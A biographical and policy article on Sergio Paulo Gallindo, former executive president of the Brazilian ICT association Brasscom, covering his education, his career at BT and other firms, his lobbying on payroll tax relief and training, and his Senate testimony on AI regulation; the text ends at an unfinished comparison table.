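# The career of Sergio Paulo Gallindo, lawyer and former executive president of Brasscom

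## Training and corporate career up to 2014

Sergio Paulo Gomes Gallindo is a Brazilian engineer, computer scientist and lawyer. He ran the Brazilian business of BT, the British telecommunications company, from 2009 to 2014, and then became executive president of Brasscom, the association of information and communication technology (ICT) companies in Brazil. He held that post when the Brazilian Congress began drafting a law on artificial intelligence, and he addressed the Senate on the subject in 2021 and 2022. His career is of interest mainly because, as the companies' spokesman in those debates, he had degrees in electronics, computing and law and had managed a member company.

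He usually appears as Sergio Paulo Gallindo, without "Gomes", though academic catalogues use his full name. His surname is sometimes misspelled "Galindo". In *Sergio Paulo Gallindo to Take Over as CEO of Brasscom*, a news report on the 2014 appointment, Ammachchi mistook "Paulo" for his surname.

Brasscom is a non-profit association based in São Paulo. It promotes the ICT sector and represents its members before government, which under the bylaws approved in September 2025 expressly includes proposing new laws (Brasscom, 2025). The bylaws define the sector broadly, from software, hardware and internet access to cloud services, social networks, online marketplaces and artificial intelligence. According to Brasscom's sustainability report (Brasscom, 2025), the sector produced R$762.4 billion in 2024, or 6.5% of Brazil's GDP, and provided 2.1 million jobs. The members range from multinationals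 to small firms. In his June slides, *Dia Nacional de Proteção de Dados no Brasil*, Gallindo (2022) counted 87 business groups, of which 62 sold ICT services and 47 sold software, so some sold both. Forty-six of the groups had Latin American capital, 25 North American, nine European and seven Asian.

The association has two presidents. The president of the board, or chair, comes from a member company. The members elect the chair from among the directors, who must run companies themselves. The executive president works for the association. The board appoints the executive president for up to two years at a time and sets the salary, but the members' general assembly holds the power to end the appointment early. The executive president manages the staff, represents the association before courts and public bodies, and attends board meetings without a vote. Brasscom slides from 2021 list Laércio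 Cosentino, founder of the Brazilian software company TOTVS, as chair and Gallindo as executive president.

### Engineering, computing and law

The fullest account of Gallindo's education is a few lines long. It comes from Gallindo (2019), in *Formação Educacional e Empregabilidade em TIC*, a magazine article on computing courses and jobs that ends with a note on its author. The note lists four degrees:

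- electronic engineering at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro (UFRJ);
- a master's in computer science at the University of Texas at Austin, with a grant from Fulbright, the United States government's academic exchange programme;
- a bachelor's degree in law at the University of São Paulo (USP);
- a master's in law at Mackenzie Presbyterian University, also in São Paulo.

The note gives no year for any of the degrees. Mackenzie's library dates the dissertation for the last one, *Marco Civil da Internet e serviços na nuvem* (Gallindo, 2017), to 8 February 2017, when Gallindo was already running Brasscom. The years at UFRJ, Texas and USP are not established, so their order can only be inferred.

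Gallindo almost certainly earned his electronic engineering degree before his master's in Texas, since American master's programmes expect a first degree and engineering is a more natural preparation for computer science than law. When Ammachchi reported the 2014 appointment, he described Gallindo as a lawyer and a computer science graduate. A Brazilian *advogado* needs both a law degree and registration with the bar, so Gallindo had completed his USP law degree by then, unless Ammachchi used the word loosely. It is unclear how long before 2014 Gallindo earned it. He is very unlikely to have studied for it alongside the engineering degree, which he took in Rio de Janeiro, some 400 kilometres from São Paulo.

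The order in which Gallindo lists his degrees is another clue to when he earned them. He names his two master's degrees before his two bachelor's degrees, and in each pair he puts law before the technical subject. The master's degrees are in reverse chronological order, since he had the Texas degree by 2014 and earned the Mackenzie one in 2017. If the bachelor's degrees follow the same pattern, he earned the USP degree after the UFRJ one. But he may have listed law first to present himself primarily as a lawyer, and the note does put the word "Advogado" (lawyer) before all four degrees.

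Gallindo most likely studied engineering first, then computing, then law, though only the last step, his 2017 master's, has a firm date. The label "lawyer" is more clearly misleading about his work than about his studies, since none of the posts he lists before 2014 was a legal one. He was a telecommunications executive who also had, or was acquiring, legal training.

### Nortel and GVT

Before joining BT, Gallindo was vice-president of Nortel in Brazil and executive director for corporate business at GVT, according to Ammachchi. Neither Ammachchi nor the 2019 author's note gives dates for these two posts, and their order is uncertain. Both texts mention Nortel first, but the 2019 note starts with BT, the most recent of the three employers, so it may be in reverse chronological order, which would put GVT before Nortel.

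Nortel was a Canadian maker of telecommunications equipment. In Brazil it sold to telephone companies and to large businesses that ran their own networks. Light Reading (2006) carried an announcement that the operator Embratel had chosen Nortel to replace the São Paulo network behind Livre, a home telephone service that reached customers by radio instead of by wire. Nortel was also to become the main supplier of wireless equipment for Livre across the country. Thomasnet's *Usiminas and Cosipa Reduces Operating Costs with Network Upgrade from Nortel* describes how a new network connected a steel group's 27 branches, gave 6,000 employees wireless access and left room for internet telephony and videoconferencing. Without dates for Gallindo's time at Nortel, neither contract can be attributed to him.

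José Formoso, who welcomed the deal in 2006 as Embratel's chief executive, was by 2021 a vice-chair of Brasscom's board and one of the directors to whom Gallindo answered.

GVT, short for Global Village Telecom, was an operator, selling connections rather than the equipment behind them. Gallindo's title suggests that he worked in the part of the company that served businesses, not households. GVT operated for about fifteen years before Telefónica, the Spanish group that owns the Brazilian operator Vivo, took it over. Gallindo's time there therefore fell between the turn of the century and his move to BT, which came in 2009 at the latest. *Growing Fast and Profitably in High Competive Telecom Industry*, a business school teaching case (Fernandes and Sartori, 2022), describes how Telefónica's chief executive offered €6.7 billion for GVT in July 2014, at least five years after Gallindo had left.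 He made the offer to Vincent Bolloré, chairman of GVT's French owner, Vivendi.

### BT in Latin America and Brazil

Gallindo first held management posts at BT in Latin America, but the 2019 note omits their titles and dates. He then served as *diretor presidente*, or chief executive, of BT in Brazil from 2009 to 2014, the first firm dates in his working life. Ammachchi confirms the end of this period, reporting that Gallindo had run BT in Brazil until a month before the news of the Brasscom appointment.

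BT sells home telephones in Britain, but its Latin American business belonged to a division called BT Global Services. ITWeb's *Luis 'Alvarez to become CEO of BT Global Services* (2012) describes the division as running networks and related IT services for large international companies. Luis Alvarez, who became its head that year, had previously overseen its business across Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Latin America, including Brazil.

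Within Latin America, though, BT's investments had made Brazil its regional headquarters, according to a BT speaker in an undated transcript published by CADE, Brazil's competition authority. BT offered maintenance in 42 Brazilian cities and had about 500 employees in the country, including those of a second company, transcribed as "Consat". The only clients the speaker mentioned were public ones, the state savings bank Caixa Econômica Federal and the Ministry of Communications.

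If BT's regional headquarters was still in Brazil in 2009, Gallindo's move from regional posts to the top job there took him to the company's most important office on the continent. The Brazilian operation was mid-sized, with hundreds of employees. Its customers were companies and public bodies, much like those of the ICT service firms that make up most of Brasscom's membership. The Brazilian operation is probably a better guide to his later work than the size of BT as a whole.

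### From BT's representative to Brasscom director

Gallindo began representing BT at Brasscom in 2009, the year he took charge of BT's Brazilian company, and was elected to the association's board in 2012. Ammachchi gives both dates. He therefore spent five years at the association as BT's representative, about two of them as a director, before he worked for it.

Brasscom's current bylaws, which may differ from those in force in 2012, allow between 11 and 15 directors, with terms of up to two years. Candidates must live in Brazil and run their company's business there, or in a wider region that includes it, and a director who leaves the company loses the seat. Gallindo would have qualified under these rules as head of BT in Brazil. The candidates for the June 2026 election, presented in Brasscom's *Assembleia Geral Ordinária* (2026), include the heads of IBM, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services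 and Accenture in Brazil.

Members' votes in board elections depend on their category. Founding members, which took part in creating the association or in its restructuring of August 2007, have two votes each, as do full members, which pay larger contributions. The *efetivas* have one vote each, and the small and medium-sized firms that join as *colaboradoras* have none. In June 2022 there were eight founders, four full members and 43 *efetivas*, so under these rules the founders and full members would have 24 of 67 votes. That is too few to win an election alone, but they nominate the candidates for all but two of the seats, and the founders alone can amend the bylaws.

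The board also settles the association's position when members cannot agree on an important or sensitive matter, under the internal rules that Brasscom (2025) adopted in March of that year. A committee under the chair proposes the executive president's yearly targets, reviews the results and recommends changes in pay. These rules are recent too, but the board already supervised lobbying in Gallindo's time. Brasscom (2022) reported that in 2021 it worked intensively with all three branches of government, supervised by the board and its other governing bodies. An executive president therefore gives a Senate committee the organisation's position, which may differ from his own view.

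Gallindo was a director of Brasscom before he became its executive president. In 2014 he left BT for the salaried post, in which he argued publicly for positions he had helped to set as a director. Affonso Nina, who later held the same office, had also been a director first.

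## Executive president of Brasscom, from the 2014 appointment to the handover

Gallindo became executive president of Brasscom in the first half of 2014. The exact month is uncertain, but Ammachchi reported the appointment while Brazil was still preparing for the football World Cup, which began on 12 June. Gallindo succeeded Antonio Carlos Rego Gil, who stayed on as a guest adviser.

Brasscom announced that it would do more to make Brazilian IT firms innovative and competitive, promote cloud services, and pay special attention to start-ups and to smaller firms with high potential. Ammachchi credits Brasscom with having already persuaded President Dilma Rousseff's government to set aside US$2 billion to educate Brazilian ICT students at leading foreign universities.

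Membership figures suggest that Brasscom did draw in smaller firms. *Seminário Internet das Coisas* (Gallindo, 2018) listed 68 member groups in November 2018, and *Audiência Pública na Comissão de Finanças e Tributação* (Gallindo, 2021) listed 89 in August 2021. Nearly all of the increase came from smaller firms, the *colaboradoras*, which rose from 16 to 35. In its 2026 election, Brasscom reserved one of the board's 11 to 15 seats for them. If it divided seats similarly in Gallindo's time, the growth hardly changed who controlled the association.

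### Trade, connected devices and tax reform

Much of Gallindo's public work took place in Congress, where committees hear from officials, academics and interested parties. Brasscom also lobbied candidates. During one election campaign in Gallindo's time, it published a plan for a "digital and competitive Brazil" with two other software and IT associations, ABES and Assespro, according to ABES's *Associações de TIC entregam proposta de plano aos comitês eleitorais*.

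On 11 May 2017 Gallindo spoke to the science and technology committee of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, about tax incentives for technology. The European Union and Japan had challenged several Brazilian incentives at the World Trade Organization (WTO), arguing that they favoured goods made in Brazil over imports. One was the Lei de Informática, which cut taxes for companies that made electronics in Brazil and spent money on research.

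Gallindo (2017) argued in *Incentivo às Tecnologias da Informação e Comunicação na Era Digital* that the law had worked for electronics manufacturers but left out most of the sector. Software and services accounted for 52.6% of ICT suppliers' revenue in 2015, but only 4% of the revenue of the 510 companies that had reported under the law for 2014.

He wanted a new scheme that did not discriminate by the origin of companies or of the components they bought. It would support software development, prototypes and pilot projects as well as basic research. He also asked for simpler work visas for foreign specialists and lower costs for data centres. Such a scheme would have addressed much of the WTO complaint. It also suited Brasscom, whose members included both Brazilian companies and the local subsidiaries of multinationals. The WTO ruled against Brazil, and in 2019 Gallindo still listed the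 resulting uncertainty among the problems of hardware makers.

The seminar of 6 November 2018 was about the internet of things, meaning equipment such as meters, vehicles and farm machinery that sends and receives data. Gallindo forecast that Brazil would spend R$169.7 billion on it and R$1.1 billion on artificial intelligence between 2018 and 2021. He called for a review of the taxes on connections between machines and for tax relief on investment in data centres. He argued that Brazil was the most expensive country in which to build a data centre, though his evidence was a 2012 study by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan.

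His spending forecasts depended heavily on the exchange rate. In September 2019 he forecast spending of R$155.2 billion on the internet of things from 2019 to 2022. This was lower in reais than the previous year's forecast, but both come to about US$48.6 billion at the exchange rate printed on each year's slides.

He gave the 2019 figure on 17 September, at a hearing on tax reform held by the Chamber's special committee on PEC 45/2019. This proposed constitutional amendment would merge several consumption taxes into a single tax on goods and services. In *Audiência Pública na Comissão Especial da PEC nº 45/2019, Reforma Tributária*, Gallindo (2019) supported the proposal together with a set of changes known as Amendment 44. Vitor Lippi, one of the deputies behind Amendment 44, had requested the hearing.

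Amendment 44 would have abolished all payroll levies in every sector and funded social security from the new tax. It would also have given companies a tax credit on wages. Under such a tax, a company that buys a service can deduct the tax included in the price, but it has nothing to deduct when its own employees do the same work. The credit would have removed this reason to replace employees with contractors. Another clause would have limited Brazil's total tax burden to 28% of GDP within ten years of the transition. Congress adopted the tax reform in December 2023 but left the payroll levies in place.

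### The payroll levy

Gallindo brought up payroll tax in his slides at all three of these events. Brazilian employers normally pay a social security contribution equal to 20% of their wage bill. For IT companies and some others, a 2011 law replaced this with a 2.5% levy on gross revenue. Congress cut the rate to 2% in 2012, extended the scheme to more sectors, and in 2014 removed its expiry date. In 2015 it raised the rate to 4.5% but let companies return to the 20% contribution.

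The levy on revenue favours companies that spend heavily on staff. A company with revenue of R$100 million and wages of R$50 million would pay R$10 million under the old system and R$4.5 million under the new one. At a rate of 4.5%, any company whose wages exceed 22.5% of its revenue pays less under the new system. At 2%, the threshold was 10%. Wages are the largest cost for software and IT service firms, so many of Brasscom's members stood to gain.

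In 2017 the government issued a provisional measure, MP 774, to return most sectors, including ICT, to the 20% contribution. Gallindo opposed it at the May hearing. By Brasscom's figures, the sector's revenue had grown by 12% a year between 2010 and 2015, before adjusting for inflation, and its workforce had grown by 95,167. He acknowledged that some of these people might already have been working informally. When the higher rate took effect in 2016, revenue growth slowed to 5.5% and the sector lost 13,000 jobs, which he attributed to both the tax and the recession. He forecast that the 20% contribution would destroy 83,000 jobs by 2019, while keeping the levy on revenue would add 21,000.

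Gallindo also argued that the relief paid for itself. Receipts from the employers' contribution fell by R$813 million in 2012, but increases in employees' income tax and in payments into the FGTS, a severance fund, offset almost half of that loss. In 2013 the three sources together brought in R$500 million more than in 2011, and by 2016 Brasscom counted a cumulative gain of R$4.2 billion.

This calculation makes the policy look better than it should, because it compares each year's receipts with those of 2011 rather than with what a 20% contribution would have raised on the larger wage bills of later years. Brasscom's own figures show average pay rising by 14.3% a year up to 2015, so receipts from the old contribution would have grown much faster than the combined receipts, which rose by 8.3% a year. Payments into the FGTS also belong to the workers, so they are not tax revenue in the ordinary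 sense. Gallindo's argument holds only if wages and jobs would have grown far more slowly without the relief, which critics of the policy doubted.

The government withdrew MP 774 in August 2017. A 2018 law then ended the relief for some sectors and kept it temporarily for others, including ICT. Gallindo called for permanent relief at the seminar that November. On 25 August 2021, he asked the Chamber's finance and taxation committee for the relief to continue. It was then due to expire at the end of the year.

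He could now compare employment in the sectors that kept the relief with employment in those that lost it. In the sectors that kept it, employment rose from 7.73 million in 2017 to 8.16 million in the first half of 2021, a gain of about 425,000, or 5.5%, though one slide wrongly shows 42.5%. In the 13 sectors that lost the relief, employment fell by 33,337.

For ICT alone, Brasscom projected that companies would hire 381,000 people if the relief continued (the slide shows "381", presumably in thousands) and that ending it would eliminate 438,000 job opportunities. It also calculated that the levy on revenue would bring in R$13.9 billion more than the payroll contribution between 2021 and 2025.

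The comparison between sectors is better evidence than the 2017 growth figures, but it is not conclusive. Congress chose which sectors kept the relief, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The period also includes the pandemic, which raised demand for software and online services regardless of how their suppliers were taxed.

Economists objected that the relief cost too much for the jobs it supported, and that companies would have hired many of the same people anyway. In February 2015, finance minister Joaquim Levy, himself an economist, said the relief cost R$25 billion a year and had not protected jobs.

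Congress sided with the companies, and Law 14.288 of 2021 extended the relief to the end of 2023. Congress then extended it to the end of 2027, overriding a veto by President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. In 2024 a compromise law replaced that extension with a gradual return to the payroll contribution, starting in 2025 and reaching the full 20% in 2028. Gallindo's request succeeded, though he did not get the permanent relief he had sought in 2018.

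### The 2019 study of training

Brasscom's other long-running concern was a shortage of trained staff. In his November 2019 article on computing courses and jobs, Gallindo drew on a Brasscom study that projected Brazil would need 420,000 more software and ICT service professionals between 2019 and 2024, or 70,000 a year. Higher education was producing only 46,000 computing graduates a year.

The 420,000 figure is closer to a target than a forecast. Brasscom assumed that software and ICT services would grow by 12.2% a year, roughly their rate between 2010 and 2015, and calculated how many people that would take. At this rate, output would double in six years, to R$201.5 billion. But the boom had ended by then, and the ICT sector as a whole grew by only 4.2% in 2018. At the tax hearing two months earlier, Gallindo had described the doubling as a goal that Brazil could reach with consistent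 public policies.

The total also contains a small error. The article divides it into 329,000 people at ICT companies and 99,000 in the IT departments of other businesses, which add up to 428,000. One of the September slides lists 92,000 for the IT departments, which fits much better.

Gallindo looked at classroom courses in 2017 to find out where graduates were being lost. Public and private institutions offered 389,461 places, but students took up only 32% of them, or about 125,000. That year 37,719 students graduated. Gallindo put the loss at 69% and called the inefficiency shocking. Only 55% of the graduates went to work for ICT companies, or about 21,000 new recruits a year.

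The 69% appears to come from comparing one year's graduates with the same year's entrants, who are different people, so it is only a rough measure of how many students drop out. It is still plausible, because Gallindo also reported a dropout rate of 32.2% across 12 types of course. If that is a yearly rate, about 69% of students would drop out within three years.

At the September hearing he had projected a shortfall of 260,000 professionals by 2024 if nothing changed. Subtracting six years of graduates from the projected demand gives a gap of 144,000. He had presumably allowed for graduates who take jobs elsewhere, since counting only 55% of the graduates raises the gap to nearly 270,000.

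Gallindo proposed several remedies:

- **More places:** 12.3% more on *tecnólogo* courses, which are shorter than a bachelor's degree and lead to work sooner, and 5.4% more on bachelor's courses.
- **Fewer dropouts:** attention to students' finances, because the students most likely to leave were those at private institutions without a state-backed loan or scholarship.
- **Better courses:** official assessors had rated 54% of courses at public institutions and 35% at private ones as unsatisfactory.
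- **An earlier start:** computing in both ordinary and vocational secondary schools.
- **A new curriculum:** cloud computing, data analysis, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence, along with teamwork, business organisation and the basics of internet and data protection law.

He wrote that with these changes companies could hire 125,701 professionals in 2024. The proposal for more places is the weakest, since two-thirds of the existing ones were empty. The case for helping students finish is much stronger, because some courses were clearly doing better than others, with dropout rates ranging from 22.9% in software engineering to 40.4% in networks and internet courses.

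Brasscom's members stood to benefit from a larger supply of graduates, which would lower their staff costs. But the sector's high pay was consistent with a real shortage. In June 2021 software and service companies were paying an average of R$4,695, which Gallindo put at 2.4 times the national average wage.

Later figures suggest that the demand was real but that the lack of graduates limited hiring less than the study implied. *Audiência Pública Comissão Senado Futuro* (Gallindo, 2022) counts about 333,000 more jobs in ICT companies and in-house IT departments in 2021 than in 2018, although Brasscom had changed its method in the meantime. That is over 100,000 a year, more than twice the annual number of computing graduates, so many recruits must have come by other routes. On a wider count that includes telecommunications, employment rose from 1.52 million in 2018 to 2.02 million in 2022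 (Brasscom, *Relatório Setorial 2022*, 2023) and 2.1 million in 2024 (Brasscom, *Relatório ESG*, 2025).

### Posts outside Brasscom

While running Brasscom, Gallindo also sat on two government bodies and several private councils. The note at the end of his 2019 article gives dates for the government posts and lists the others as current in November 2019, without start dates.

| Body | What it does | Gallindo's role |
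|---|---|---|
| Economic and Social Development Council | Brings together people from business, unions and civil society to advise the president | Member, 2016 to 2018 |
| National council on cutting bureaucracy | Advised the federal government on simplifying its rules and services | Member of the executive committee, 2017 to 2018 |
| FIESP | Represents industry in the state of São Paulo | Member of its council on innovation and competitiveness |
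| FecomercioSP | Represents retail, service and tourism businesses in the state | Member of its council on employment and labour relations |
| BETT Educar | Holds an education technology fair in São Paulo | Member of the advisory council |
| Instituto da Oportunidade Social | Gives free job training to young people and people with disabilities | Member of the advisory council |

Most of these posts were closely related to his work at Brasscom. One of the association's objectives for 2018 and 2019 was to become the presidency's point of reference on innovation, and a seat on the president's advisory council was useful for that. FecomercioSP's council dealt with employment, and the last two bodies dealt with education and training. He held both government posts during the presidency of Michel Temer, who left office at the end of 2018.

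Gallindo also belonged to Harvard Business School Angels of Brazil, a group of private investors in start-ups. In 2019 he received the Order of Afro-Brazilian Merit from Zumbi dos Palmares, a college in São Paulo, and Afrobras, an organisation that promotes the inclusion of Black Brazilians.

### The handover to Affonso Nina

Gallindo's last dated appearance as executive president was on 14 December 2022, at a Senate hearing on the security of Brazil's electronic voting machines. Jair Bolsonaro, who had repeatedly questioned the machines, had lost the presidential election six weeks earlier. Gallindo defended the machines, pointing out that they have no hardware for connecting to a network and run only software that the electoral court has digitally signed. He added that nobody had proved fraud affecting the votes since the machines came into use in 1996. In public tests in 2021, a Federal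 Police team had got around some controls in a related program but could not alter a vote or reveal how anyone had voted.

Affonso Nina succeeded him between that hearing and April 2024, probably in 2023. The Senado Federal lists Nina as executive president at a hearing with mayors' representatives and Finance Ministry lawyers. According to another Senado Federal record, Senator Efraim Filho was still asking for changes to what appears to be the same guest list on 3 May 2023. The hearing was most likely about Efraim Filho's bill to extend the payroll relief, which became law that December. If so, Nina had taken over both the presidency and Gallindo's longest-running case before the bill became law.

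Nina's background is similar to Gallindo's. He is also an electronic engineer, with a degree from the Aeronautics Institute of Technology (ITA) and an MBA from Columbia University, according to SET's *Affonso Nina*. He had spent 35 years in IT and financial services, at companies including HP, GE and the IT services group Sonda, and had headed several businesses. He was already on Brasscom's board in 2021. Like Gallindo, he has combined the job with a seat on a government council, in his case the National Council for Industrial Development, according to New Energy Events' *Affonso Nina*.

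Brasscom's priorities changed little. In July 2024 it returned to Brasília with *Demanda de Talentos* (2024), a presentation on the shortage of IT professionals. That October, Nina appointed Roberta Piozzi as the new director of education projects and described training as a cause that Brasscom had always championed, according to IT Section's *Roberta Piozzi é nomeada diretora de projetos e parcerias em educação* (2024). Brasscom's membership, however, fell from 87 groups in December 2022 to 79 in July 2024.

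Brasscom's members re-elected Laércio Cosentino as chair of the board on 10 June 2026, for a term running to 2028 (TeleSíntese, *Laércio Cosentino é reconduzido à presidência do Conselho da Brasscom*, 2026). Nina was almost certainly still executive president, since Brasscom had invited new candidates in that election to a meeting with Cosentino and Nina about the board's responsibilities. It is unclear why Gallindo left or what work he has done since.

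## From internet law to the Senate's hearings on AI, 2017 to 2022

Gallindo was invited to speak about artificial intelligence because he led Brasscom. Gallindo (2022), in *Audiência Pública*, told the Senate that the association had published a charter of AI principles and that 20 of its 87 member groups had an AI business by April 2022. His testimony drew heavily on the legal training he had completed while running Brasscom. He also told the senators that he had run AI experiments at the University of Texas in the 1990s, which suggests he earned his computer science degree around that time.

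### The dissertation on the Marco Civil

In his 2017 master's dissertation, Gallindo asks how to interpret the Marco Civil da Internet, the 2014 law on rights and duties online, and which taxes apply to cloud services.

The part on interpretation concentrates on net neutrality, the requirement that network operators treat all data alike, whatever its content, origin or destination. Gallindo interprets the law through its own principles. Unlike rules, which either apply to a case or do not, principles can conflict, so he weighs them against each other. The Marco Civil, for example, protects net neutrality, but it also protects the freedom of business models where this does not conflict with the law's other principles. If a mobile operator lets customers use one messaging app without touching their data allowance, the interpreter must decide whether that is a legitimate commercial offer or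 unequal treatment of the app's rivals.

The tax question arises because cloud services fit neither of the older ways of selling technology. Companies used to buy computers as goods and software under perpetual licences, usually paying once and recording the purchase as an asset that lost value over time. Cloud customers get processing capacity and software over the internet and pay according to use. In Brazil, the classification also affected who collected the tax, since states taxed goods and municipalities taxed most services. Gallindo therefore started from the legal nature of each product and looked for the tax whose triggering event matched it.

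The dissertation's subtitle describes legal interpretation and taxation as "inducers" of technological innovation. In Brazilian economic law, a state acts by direction when it gives firms binding commands, and by induction when it offers incentives that leave them free to choose. Gallindo was particularly interested in induction, a natural interest for someone who was also asking Congress for tax relief. He later used the same distinction when discussing AI.

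### Five minutes in July 2021

Gallindo spoke on other digital subjects in these years, including at hearings on digital government in May 2021 and data protection in June 2022. He made his first detailed proposals for an AI law on 16 July 2021, at a remote Senate debate on PL 872/2021. This short bill by Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo set out ethical principles and guidelines for AI. Senators had already proposed 17 amendments to it, on matters from jobs to civil liability.

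According to Senado Federal's *81ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2021), twelve guests had five minutes each to speak. Gallindo gave up his turn to Fabricio da Mota Alves, a member of the national data protection council, who had asked to swap. Mota Alves argued that principles would not be enough. He said companies should have to document what their systems did, and a public body, perhaps the data protection authority, should be able to punish them.

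Gallindo, speaking next, wanted a law that did more to promote AI than to restrain it. He accepted regulation for industries such as telecommunications, where competitors depend on infrastructure they cannot easily duplicate. For other technologies, he said, most leading countries let development happen and encouraged it. His outline of a law included definitions, compensation for harm, limits on government use and an advisory council, but he described its main purpose as funding AI and training people to work on it.

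He supported this by saying that public investment in AI amounted to only 1.3% of private investment. According to the transcript, he put private investment at R$115 billion over four years, but his slides from the following April give R$11.5 billion, and only the lower figure produces 1.3%. The public total, R$150.5 million over five years, is also doubtful. About half of it was to come from companies, and it appears to include only one of a programme's eight planned research centres. Correcting for both gives a public share of about 1%, which still supports his point.

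Senator Eduardo Gomes, who was responsible for reporting on the bill, asked what legal structures Congress should consider. Gallindo replied that there was no precedent among advanced countries for regulating technology, and named the United States, China and Europe. That claim was too broad, because the European Commission had proposed detailed AI rules in April, as Gomes had pointed out in his question. Gallindo's claim that victims could already seek compensation under Brazil's Civil Code was better supported.

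He was more willing to restrict the state. When a member of the public asked how to prevent AI from creating continuous surveillance, Gallindo volunteered to answer. He defended security cameras as a response to violence, but said the law should limit what public authorities could do with the information.

Most of the other business representatives also urged caution. Rafael Krug, of the IT federation Fenainfo, called regulation premature. Igor Luna, of the Brazilian Chamber of the Digital Economy, wanted the law to set general guidelines and existing regulators to write the detailed rules. Dora Kaufman, a professor at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo, thought the Brazilian bills were too thin. She noted that the European proposal had 108 pages, while the Chamber of Deputies' PL 21/2020 had seven and the Senate's bill had four.

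### The proposals of April 2022

The Chamber passed PL 21/2020 later in 2021. Brasscom had lobbied hard on the bill, which relied on general principles, and thought it was good but could be improved. In February 2022 the president of the Senate appointed a commission of 18 jurists to draft a replacement for PL 21/2020, PL 872/2021 and an older Senate bill, PL 5051/2019. Mota Alves was a member and chaired the session at which Gallindo next spoke.

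That hearing took place on 29 April 2022. Gallindo joined the fifth panel, on experiences in different sectors, by video and had 15 minutes to speak. A moderator had announced him as the last speaker, but the transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), shows Bruno Jorge Soares of the industrial development agency ABDI speaking after him.

Gallindo began with the definition of AI. He wanted the law to state that AI is software, as the European proposal did, because Brazil had a history of disputes over software copyright and which taxes applied to software, and a new legal category could reopen them. This concern closely resembles the tax question in his dissertation, where the legal nature of a cloud service determines how the state may tax it.

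He also wanted the law to list the techniques that count as AI. He found the OECD's definition, which describes what AI systems do, too ethereal to give companies legal certainty. The European proposal added an annex listing machine learning, methods based on logic and knowledge, and statistical and search methods. Gallindo said he normally opposed writing technology into laws, since it changes, but AI seemed to be an exception. He suggested safeguards so that the list would not hold back new methods.

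His own list shows how hard this would be. The slide Gallindo referred the commission to includes techniques, such as machine learning and Bayesian networks, alongside uses, such as facial recognition and autonomous vehicles. A broad list could also cover software that nobody had thought of as AI. Crisleine Yamaji, of the banking federation Febraban, warned the same panel that overly broad definitions could create uncertainty about systems banks already used.

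Gallindo proposed combining European and American practice for enforcement. Brazil's constitution already gave the federal government sole power to legislate on computing, so one national law could set the framework. Existing regulators would oversee AI in their own fields, which was how he understood the aim of a 2019 United States executive order. For example, he thought Anvisa, the health regulator, was better qualified to judge medical AI than any other part of the government.

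An advisory council would coordinate this work, issue opinions and promote AI. Gallindo modelled it on the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, whose 21 members come from government, business, civil society and the scientific community. He argued that this arrangement would cost less than a new agency. Thiago Sombra, a member of the commission, asked whether he foresaw conflicts between a new law and the regulators' existing rules. Gallindo said he did not, but that his answer was provisional because Brasscom had not studied the matter.

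Gallindo wanted the rules on compensation to follow the LGPD, Brazil's data protection law. Under fault-based liability, a company pays only if it acted wrongly, whereas under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Gallindo read article 42 of the LGPD as based on fault, but as letting judges make the company prove it was not at fault. He thought this suited AI because several firms may contribute to one system, just as several may handle the same personal data. His reading is contestable because article 42 does not mention fault, and Brazilian lawyers disagree about which kind of liability it creates.

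Gallindo also thought the law should encourage companies to adopt codes of conduct, as the LGPD does. In his view, biased AI came from biased data, which reflected bias in society, and good corporate governance was a powerful way to prevent it.

His last major proposal was to define what the state could do with AI, which he said PL 21/2020 had failed to address. Asked about facial recognition, he called continuous monitoring of the whole population unthinkable, but would let the police use sensitive data in a criminal case with a judge's permission. He said this was his personal view, not Brasscom's. Pedro Hartung of Instituto Alana, a children's rights organisation, replied that a judge's approval would not make the technology reliable, and cited a University of Essex study in which it had failed in most cases.

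### Direction, induction and the timing of regulation

The most far-reaching proposal was to regulate after the fact wherever possible. One of Gallindo's slides divides state action into two columns. The first links regulation in advance with direction, for essential services, specialised professions, scarce public resources and natural monopolies. The second links regulation after the fact, or no regulation, with induction, for markets with many competitors or continuous innovation. In those markets, competition and consumer authorities step in when something goes wrong.

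The slide clearly resembles the dissertation, and Gallindo probably took the idea from his legal studies. This is an inference, because the slide cites no source and he had told senators in 2021 that the concepts were well established in law. He also stretched the concepts by putting late regulation and induction in the same column. A fine for a cartel comes after the fact, but it is still a command, not an incentive. Grouping the two makes a decision to wait look like an active policy. The public funding for AI is the part of his plan that best fits the dissertation.

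Estela Aranha, another member of the commission, questioned the preference for late regulation. She argued that compensation works when harm falls on individuals and money can repair it, but that the state needs to act earlier, through licences, testing or even bans, when harm is irreversible or affects society as a whole.

Gallindo answered that hydroelectric and nuclear plants both generate electricity but are regulated differently, and AI might be used in either. He argued that the law should therefore not choose one kind of regulation for the whole technology. Aranha took this as agreement that the law should regulate uses. This was a considerable concession, because the slide mentions systemic risk but sorts activities mainly by their market. Many competing firms can sell facial recognition, so it would fall in the lightly regulated column regardless of how much harm a mistaken arrest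 might do.

Other speakers that day wanted the law to settle more at the outset. One was Gustavo Xavier de Camargo, legal adviser to P&D Brasil, which represents Brazilian companies that invest heavily in research and development. Like Brasscom, P&D Brasil wanted to spare low-risk industrial uses from heavy obligations and appealed to legal certainty, but it expected a regulator to provide that certainty. Camargo wanted the law to settle the regulatory model, preferably with a central body to set basic rules and coordinate the sector regulators. He also asked for penalties to be defined in advance. Without clear rules, he argued, companies would wait years for the courts to settle the law's meaning, and uncertainty would make investment more expensive.

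Hartung's case for protecting children was harder to reconcile with waiting. Children made up about a third of internet users, he said, and AI affected them through advertising, school decisions and connected toys as well as products designed for them. Alana had tested Hello Barbie, a talking doll, and found that it kept steering conversations towards fashion. Hartung wanted developers to build children's rights into systems from the start, and the law to treat any use that violated those rights as an unacceptable risk. He asked for this protection throughout the law, not in a separate chapter. Court-awarded damages cannot undo harm to a child's development, so this is the kind of harm for which Aranha wanted early intervention.

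Like Gallindo, Yamaji favoured fault-based liability with a reversed burden of proof. Filipe Medon, a member of the commission, was more cautious. Some speakers had cited the European Parliament's 2020 resolution on AI liability in favour of fault-based liability, but Medon pointed out that the resolution presumed the operator to be at fault, and only for low-risk systems.

### What the commission drafted

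The commission delivered its draft in December 2022. Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022) allows a comparison with most of Gallindo's proposals.

| Gallindo's proposal | The commission's draft |
|---|---|
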